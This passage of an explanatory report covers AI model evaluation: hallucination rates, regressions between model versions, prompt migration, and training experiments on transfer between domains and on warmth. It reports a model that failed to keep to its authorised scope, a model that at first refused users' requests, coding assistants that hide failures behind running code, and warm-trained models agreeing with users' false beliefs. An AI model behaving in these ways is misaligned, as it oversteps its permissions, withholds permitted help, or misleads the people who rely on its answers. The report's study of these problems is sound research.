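By November 2026 some models had far lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 11 percent and the highest net score, 54. The two figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly.

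| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | Original | 1.1 |
| Correct answers | 57% | about 59% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 11% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 37% | about 5% |

GPT-5.5 was tested on an earlier version of the benchmark than Gemini 4 Carbon. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out saturated questions and has 3,000 in total, down from 6,000. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on the new version even though they haven't become worse. Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 percent is therefore probably more impressive than GPT-5.5's 57 percent.

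The change should affect the hallucination rate much less, because the rate depends only on wrong answers and abstentions. Dropping a question that nearly every model answers correctly removes few of either. The new questions are therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5's 86 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11 percent. But those models come from different companies, so the gap does not show how much one generation improved on the last. Comparing Google's own models is a better guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was around 80 percent or higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was 50 percent. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11 percent.

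Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the list but is not among the top three by net score. It must therefore answer fewer than half of the questions correctly, and fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon does. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but its net score is only 46, which implies that about 22 percent of its answers were wrong. A law firm might prefer a model that more often declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, while higher accuracy might matter more to someone looking for ideas to check later.

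There is little sign that developers trained their models on the published questions. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. But Artificial Analysis asks each question only once and gives the models no search tool, so its figures show how often a model guesses when it relies on memory, but not whether it would abstain again if asked the same question.

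## Tasks that got worse from one version to the next

A regression is a case that an old model handled and its successor fails. Testers find regressions by running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results one by one. For example, if an old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the new one might fix 60 of the 100 failures but fail 30 of the cases the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
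|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent, but something that used to work now fails for 30 users. The two averages alone are not enough to calculate how many users are affected.

Researchers call the 30 broken cases negative flips, but they calculate the rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the term for image classifiers, divides them by all cases, which gives 3 percent. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the old model's correct answers, which gives 3.3 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure that divides them by the new model's errors, which gives 43 percent (30 of 70).

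An update can also disrupt users' work without any negative flips. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) points out that people learn to cope with a model's known mistakes. If the new version makes a different mistake on the same case, the old workaround may stop working.

### Small gains and many changed answers

Echterhoff and colleagues trained successive versions of small open models on the same tasks and compared them. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy rose only from 72.7 percent with Llama 1 to 72.9 percent with Llama 2. Yet 10.3 percent of all cases went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. Microsoft's Phi 2 scored eight points higher than Phi 1.5 on the same test, and only 3.1 percent of cases went from right to wrong.

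Sheng and Lu studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between December 2023 and April 2025. Average accuracy rose with every update, but on each of the six tests, every updated model also got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 | 29.3% |
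| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 | 24.7% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition problems) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 15 of 125 | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 | 2.6% |

Many of the answers lost on MMLU-Pro were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to pick an option without reasoning first. If every question had ten options and Qwen2.5 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 195 of its 1,245 right answers would have been lucky guesses. Qwen3 would miss most of those questions even if it had lost no knowledge. Lucky guesses are much less likely on GSM8K, where a model has to work out a number, and Qwen3 lost only 2.6 percent there.

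Random variation can also look like a regression. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and counted a change only if it was too large for run-to-run variation to explain. By this standard, Qwen3 improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254. On at least half of these 560 questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or ten.

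Changes that large are unlikely to be noise, although a model can make the same arbitrary guess ten times in a row. Cacioli also randomly swapped the two versions' labels, and the total of 254 losses fell within the range this produced. Swapping labels tests whether gains and losses are out of balance, so it does not show that the individual changes were noise.

Cacioli also tested how well a single run detects change, using the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. A single run missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. These shares are approximate because his totals for this pair of models are inconsistent.

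Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen3 got worse at law and better at the other three. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen3 for its higher average score could therefore have ended up with a model that was worse at legal work.

Cacioli, like Sheng and Lu, tested small models with any separate reasoning phase turned off, so the best commercial models may lose a much smaller share of their right answers.

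### Ways to reduce regressions

Echterhoff and colleagues propose MUSCLE, a method that further trains the new model on the task people will use it for. The training keeps the model close to the new version where it predicts the next token correctly, and pulls it towards the old version where it doesn't. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) on HellaSwag from 10.3 to 6.1 percent and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent.

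The method works less well when the new model is much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it slightly increased negative flips on HellaSwag, from 3.1 to 3.3 percent. Phi 1 could solve only 3 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, and pulling Phi 1.5 towards it lowered the newer model's accuracy by three points.

Another approach is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that could identify these requests and found none that worked best on every kind of task. On multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, the best sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer. On harder mathematics and programming, it often helped to compare the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer.

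They tried this on three updates, sending a tenth of the requests back to the old model. With the better of two warning signs, this fixed 29 to 40 percent of the negative flips. But the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so only one of the three updates showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points.

Later stages of training can also cause negative flips. *FlipGuard* (2024) tries to prevent those that arise when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) deals with models that learn to abstain, which may withhold answers they used to get right as they decline more often. Its method leaves the answers unchanged and only decides when to withhold one, using a threshold that depends on how many correct answers would be lost.

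MUSCLE requires training the model, and Sheng and Lu's warning signs require internal data that commercial providers don't expose, so a company that rents a commercial model usually cannot use either. It can still save a set of its own cases and run each new version on them several times.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

A model that does worse on a test has not necessarily lost the ability to do the task. The best-known example is GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June 2023 versions. One test asked the model to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, and the June version did far worse.

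Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that the test contained only prime numbers. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100 percent on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, though neither checks the numbers. A change in the model's default answer could therefore look like a loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues' revised test has 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, when it answered "composite" almost every time. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the model was giving a fixed answer fits the June version well, but it can't explain the March version's 84 percent.

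The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer was about 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. Chen and colleagues also asked the same questions without the instruction to think step by step:

| GPT-4's accuracy | Asked only for an answer | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

In March, telling GPT-4 to write out its steps raised accuracy by 24 points, but in June the model did not follow the instruction. The same happened in a second test, which asked it to count the numbers in a short range that had a certain property. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent, and the average answer shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10. These results are good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but they don't show whether the June version could still have solved the problems if made to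 write out the steps.

A change in behaviour can also look like a gain in ability. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime test rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same three months. In March it tended to write "No" before reasoning that the number was prime, and the initial "No" was marked wrong. In June it reasoned before answering.

Trying several prompts on the new version can help show whether the model lost a capability or just responds differently to the old prompt. If one of them restores the old performance, the model still has the capability. If none does, the capability may be gone, although a better prompt might still restore the performance.

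### Prompts written for an older model

Tursio, which sells a search tool for business databases, had this problem in its own product. The tool turns a question such as "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003" into a database query, using an average of 33 calls to language models. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe how the prompts the company had written for GPT-4-32k performed on two later models.

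| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | New | 100% |

GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. If a user asked for a trend "over time", it often failed to sort the results by date because the prompt didn't include that instruction. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test, so it had been capable of these tasks all along.

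The comparison favours the oldest model because Tursio developed its prompts on GPT-4-32k until every test passed, so any other model could only match that score or fall below it. GPT-4.1 may well have been better at questions outside the test suite. Tripathi and colleagues are also reporting on their own company's product, and they do not give the number of tests alongside the 98 percent pass rate, which means little without it.

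Still, the failures did affect Tursio, and it could not avoid them by keeping the old model. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview, the model Tursio moved to next.

Some regressions are harder to notice because they cause no visible error. In *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Jamie Twiss describes giving several versions of ChatGPT a program that failed because it referred to a column missing from the data. Changing the code could not supply the missing data, so the useful response was to report the problem. Older versions tended to do this or add checks to the program. Twiss argues that newer assistants more often produce code that runs without an error message but gives wrong results.

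This was a small test of a single bug, so it can't show how common such failures are. But an ordinary programming benchmark might never reveal them, because its tasks have solutions and a model that always produces working code will do well. Twiss also writes that the main models stopped improving in 2025 and then seemed to get worse. That is one user's impression, which is much weaker evidence than the test, and it conflicts with broad benchmark gains over the same period.

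### Gains that come with losses

In OpenAI's own tests, o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, hallucinated on 33 percent of the questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59 percent against 47. In the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, OpenAI attributes both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

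Training that works as intended can also make a model worse at some tasks. For example, a model trained to sound warmer may become less accurate, and a model trained to give correct answers may become worse at predicting what people will say. The second effect matters to researchers who use language models in place of human participants. To measure it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026) collected Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They checked how much probability each model gave to the responses people chose.

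Qwen's base models, which have had only pretraining, got better at this with each generation. Post-trained versions did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, including in the Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data.

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models (*d*) |
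|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap has grown eightfold, although researchers conventionally call even a *d* of 0.2 small. The wider gap also does not mean that newer chatbots predict people worse than older ones did. The base models were improving, so the post-trained versions may have improved more slowly, stayed the same or got worse. Binz and colleagues compared generations only within the Qwen family.

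One likely explanation is that people make mistakes. Someone who falls for a trick question gives the wrong answer, and a model trained to reason correctly will assign that answer a lower probability. In line with this, the gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues also tested whether post-trained models do worse because they assign too much probability to the most likely answer, and found that this could not be the only cause.

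Post-training can instead make a model better at predicting people. Centaur's developers trained it on an earlier collection of such experiments, and its predictions also improved for experiments it had not seen (*d* = 0.28). The loss in ordinary chatbots therefore seems to come from what developers train them to do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This does not show that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which would require results from both models on the same tests. But anyone who was relying on the October release had to keep using an older model.

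GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November to a mixed reception. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz collected test results and users' reactions, and concluded that the model had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

The measurements he cites are mostly good. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles with no instructions, although it scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness. It also raised the best score on a robotics benchmark from 20 to 41 percent.

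Users' impressions were less favourable. The media company Every, whose team of 30 tried the model on its own work, called it "a real step back for writing" and found that it stopped too soon on large programming jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "more work ahead" to make the new models nice to work with. But several people who used it for mathematics and other hard problems were delighted. One said the model had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5.

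These impressions are weaker evidence than the measurements. Mowshowitz chose which reactions to quote, people with strong opinions are more likely to post them, and the reviewers knew which model they were using. Some may also have used prompts and habits suited to an older model, as Tursio did. One user reported that the model at first refused to do what he asked but became good after an update, which suggests that at least some of the early trouble came from the model's behaviour.

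The impressions can still reflect real regressions that the benchmarks miss. A puzzle with a fixed goal does not test whether a model understands a vague request, and failures of taste and judgement can increase, as three did in Queen and Zou's retests. There is also less agreement on how to measure these qualities. In one set of workplace tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent for alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who considers the model "pretty misaligned", doubts that such scores measure the right thing.

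Every's complaint about writing would be easier to test. Someone could give GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same assignments, several times each, and ask editors to choose the better text without knowing which model wrote each one.

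## Training experiments on transfer between domains

Developers change many things between versions of a model, so comparing two releases can show that a skill got better or worse, but rarely why. Training experiments isolate one cause. Researchers train several copies of the same model, each on a single domain, and test each copy on the other domains. Because the copies start out identical, if one gets better at puzzles after training on mathematics, the improvement must come from that training or from chance.

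The design does not show what a copy has learned when its score rises. The copy may reason better, or it may have learned to put its final answer where the grading program looks for it.

### One step of RLVR

Most of these experiments use RLVR, the form of post-training in which a program checks the answers. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight. A program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which measures how far it is above or below the group average:

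advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A rule called clipping keeps each adjustment small. For a correct answer, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set limit, typically 20 percent.

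If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore requires the model to succeed at least occasionally. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) had this problem with hard logic puzzles in *Can One Domain Help Others?*. Training collapsed when they rewarded only complete solutions, because the model almost never produced one, so they gave partial credit for each correct cell.

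### Four experiments

Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, each on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Their logic problems were knights-and-knaves problems, in which every islander either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who lies.

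For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate new problems, so a model can't succeed by remembering old ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category of problem at a time, such as algebra or games.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) included open-ended conversation, where a program cannot check the answers. Whole answers were instead scored by a reward model, a separate language model trained on people's preferences, without a correct answer for comparison. Yin, Fu and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter model as Yang and colleagues, and varied the training questions and the type of reward separately.

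The table gives scores in percent before and after training. The changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | 9.1 | 24.1 | +15.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | Programming | 67.5 | 60.6 | −6.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Knights and knaves | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 56.4 | 68.4 | +12.0 |
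| Li and colleagues | Programming | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 56.4 | 50.8 | −5.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Science | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 41.8 | 62.6 | +20.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Logic | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 36.4 | 60.6 | +24.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Science | 10.7 | 19.6 | +9.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic | 21.3 | 30.3 | +9.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Puzzles | 2.1 | 5.9 | +3.8 |
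| Stojanovski and colleagues | Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 | +21.8 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 | +22.3 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Games | Abstract patterns (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.3 | −2.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | +24.4 |
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics | Conversation | 4.3 | 29.9 | +25.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | Conversation | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.6 | 79.2 | +7.6 |
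| Yin and colleagues | Conversation | Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.3 | +23.8 |

Training in almost any domain improves mathematics scores. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, logic problems raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics problems did (24.2 points against 25.7). Logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training in their own domain. Logic training raised the logic score by 76.6 points, while no other domain raised it by more than 12.8. Puzzle training raised the puzzle score by 26.7 points, while training in any other domain raised it by less than 4.

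*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide using Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains. They got better at logic, reading tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will output without running it) mainly when trained on problems from those same domains. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Even within mathematics, training on other domains raised scores far more on easy tests than on hard ones.

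Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The pretraining data for Qwen models includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training in another domain can bring out those skills, but it includes few logic puzzles. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not test it by changing the pretraining data.

### Better reasoning or better formatting

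The rise in puzzle scores from 9.07 to 24.08 percent is less impressive than it looks. The score is an average of two tests, and about 70 percent of the gain came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. The original model scored 0.27 percent on these and the copy trained on mathematics scored 21.46 percent, but a copy trained on programming scored 31.24 percent. A version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions scored 31.50 percent, and its score fell slightly after training on mathematics.

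The model could probably solve some zebra puzzles before it trained on programming exercises but did not give its answers in the expected form, so the exercises are unlikely to have taught it to solve them from scratch. Li and colleagues also tried different templates, the fixed text placed around each question. One trained copy scored 30.69 percent on zebra puzzles with the template from its training and 0.56 percent with Qwen's standard template.

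Other models trained on mathematics showed no such gain. Cheng and colleagues tested two that other teams had built from the same Qwen2.5-7B model. These models scored 1.00 and 0.62 percent on zebra puzzles, while the model trained on all six Guru domains scored 39.4 percent.

Low starting scores also inflate some of the other gains. Yang and colleagues' untrained model scored around 40 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 percent for the same untrained model on the same test, which is higher than any trained copy reached in Yang and colleagues' training logs. Test settings matter, since Yang and colleagues' mathematics-trained copy scored 66.3 percent in the logs and 82.8 percent in a separate evaluation. On the science test, the model started at about 10 percent and the mathematics-trained copy ended at 19.6 percent. Each question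 has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent, and the gain is weak evidence that the copy had become better at science.

The link between games and algebra is also hard to interpret. After Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on games, it solved only 3.3 percent of problems from a game it had not practised, up from zero, but its algebra score rose by 21.8 points. If the model learned so little about games in general, the algebra gain probably came from a broader habit, such as working through a problem in steps or giving an answer in the right format.

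Formatting can't explain all of the gains. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that only 1.8 percent of the untrained model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Training on conversation reduced reasoning errors from 26.6 to 20.0 percent of answers, and training on mathematics reduced them to 19.6 percent. The gain from this kind of transfer is therefore probably closer to 7 or 8 points than to the 20 points in the table. The analysis did not cover programming, where the gains were much larger.

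### Does mathematics training hurt programming?

After Li and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 70.1 to 82.0 percent, while its score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fell from 64.8 to 39.2 percent. They conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles but hurts programming, though only one of their two programming tests supports the claim about programming. MBPP scores are also very sensitive to formatting. One puzzle-trained copy of the model scored from 3.0 to 64.4 percent, depending on the template.

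In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised programming scores by 24 points on HumanEval and 17 on MBPP, although the training problems contained almost no programming. The claim that mathematics training generally harms programming ability is therefore doubtful.

Narrow mathematics training seems more likely than broad training to hurt programming performance. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's average programming score fell from 67.5 to 29.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues compared training on a broad mix of mathematics problems with training on mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems did better on hard mathematics tests but scored 9.2 points lower on the HumanEval programming test, with a sharp drop partway through training.

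### Training on several domains

Commercial developers rarely train a model on one domain alone, and mixing domains prevents some of these losses. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the copy trained on mathematics and puzzles scored 44.9 percent on programming, while the copy trained on mathematics and programming scored 75.1 percent, slightly more than one trained on programming alone. The copy trained on all three domains had the best overall average, though it scored lower on puzzles than one trained on puzzles alone.

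The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a copy on science until it scored 38.3 percent on the science test. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4 percent. When they taught mathematics before science, the science score was 40.8 percent. A developer that adds a final round of mathematics training to a finished model could therefore undo earlier gains, even if the mathematics data had no flaws.

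Mixing all the problems in a single training round avoided most of this damage. A copy trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4 percent on logic, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on science, then mathematics, then logic. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics questions with conversation and used the reward model for both, the mathematics score hardly changed and the conversation score rose by almost 20 points.

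### Learning from random rewards

If a model improves at mathematics after training on puzzles, the puzzles may have taught it something useful, or the training may have brought out mathematical skill it already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested the second possibility by using rewards that taught the model nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems but changed what earned a reward:

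| Answers rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

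Shao and colleagues found that the model's use of code explains part of the gain. Before training, the model wrote Python code to reason through 65 percent of the problems, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to 90 percent or more, even with random rewards. But this shift cannot explain the whole gain, because using code on every problem with the same 60.9 percent accuracy would have raised the score by less than 12 points.

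A 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that even a random reward can favour some behaviours because of clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 1 percent, a 20 percent limit on increases stops the rare token at 1.2 percent but never affects the common one, since its probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Over many random updates, this can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for a Qwen model includes reasoning in code.

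*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two explanations for why random rewards can help. The first is contamination. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 percent, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that stronger models benefit more. Chen (2026) argues in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without contamination, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that the effect also appears outside the Qwen family. The question remains open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

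The prompt can also shape what a model learns, even when the reward cannot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models with random rewards on strings of meaningless tokens. In Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

All four experiments in the earlier table relied mainly on Qwen models, so their gains in mathematics are weak evidence that training on science, games or logic taught those models any mathematics. Stojanovski and colleagues trained both a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same kinds of generated mathematics problems. On MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH-500 comes, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points and the Llama model gained 1.1, which is small enough to be chance.

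Whether training creates a new skill or brings out an existing one matters for forecasts, because a skill can be brought out only if the model already has it. Cheng and colleagues looked for new skills by giving models many attempts at each problem. On competition mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) caught up with the trained version when both had 64 attempts, so RLVR had mainly made existing solutions more frequent. On zebra puzzles, training extended the range of problems the model could solve, but the training mix included zebra puzzles.

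### Imitation and reinforcement

The method of training can matter as much as the domain. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written answers, often by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from the rewards. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two. They first tested more than 20 open models that do well in mathematics, and measured how far the gains carried over with a transferability index:

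index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in score divided by the original score. If a model improved by 50 percent on mathematics and by 10 percent on other tasks, the index would be 20. A negative index means that the model got worse at the other tasks as it improved at mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those trained by imitation, which often had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

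These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled test with Qwen3-14B. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, and another earned rewards for correct answers to the same mathematics problems. These are the average scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
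| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both copies of the model became much better at mathematics, but imitation lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 70.0 percent. On a programming test, the score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9 percent with imitation.

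Huan and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how far training moves a model from where it started. Reinforcement learning, which works with the model's own answers, mostly changed the probability of words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so". Imitation changed the probability of many words unrelated to the task. However, some of the losses may be formatting problems. On a test of recognising hallucinations, the copy trained by imitation fell from 35.7 to 2.3 percent, which looks more like unreadable answers than lost knowledge.

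The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so it can mislead when that gain is small. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, had an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tasks, although it got worse on two of the four tests. Its gain in mathematics was modest, and nearly all of its gain on the other tasks came from a planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 percent.

Later experiments support the warning about imitation. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its score on a science test fell from 43.4 to 10.1 percent. When they trained it on mathematics with RLVR instead, the score stayed at 43.4 percent.

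Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found that imitation training can even damage a closely related skill. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate counterexamples, which show that a mathematical claim is false. Every claim in the training data was false, and the model's success rate at recognising true claims fell from 27 percent to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 65 percent, even though the training claims were still all false. It rewarded the model only for examples that made a claim's conclusion false. When the reward also gave partial credit, for instance for meeting some of the claim's conditions, the rate rose only to 34 percent.

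### Warmth and factual accuracy

Training a model to change its style can also change its accuracy. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone while trying to keep their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the new replies.

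| Test | Increase in errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The increase was larger when users expressed sadness (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that they think he did. The original model's answer is that he did not escape and killed himself in Berlin, while the warm model's answer is that many people believe he escaped.

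Retraining alone did not cause the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This makes warmth the likely cause, although the two styles may differ in other ways. The researchers suspect that models learn to associate warmth with agreement from human writing, where people who want to sound kind often avoid contradicting each other.

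Standard benchmarks would mostly not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer could make a chatbot friendlier, see little change in its usual scores and release a model that gives worse medical advice. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less vulnerable. But flattery was one of the few effects that had grown stronger in Queen and Zou's retests, so developers have not solved the wider problem of models telling users what they want to hear.

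### What to expect from more mathematics and code

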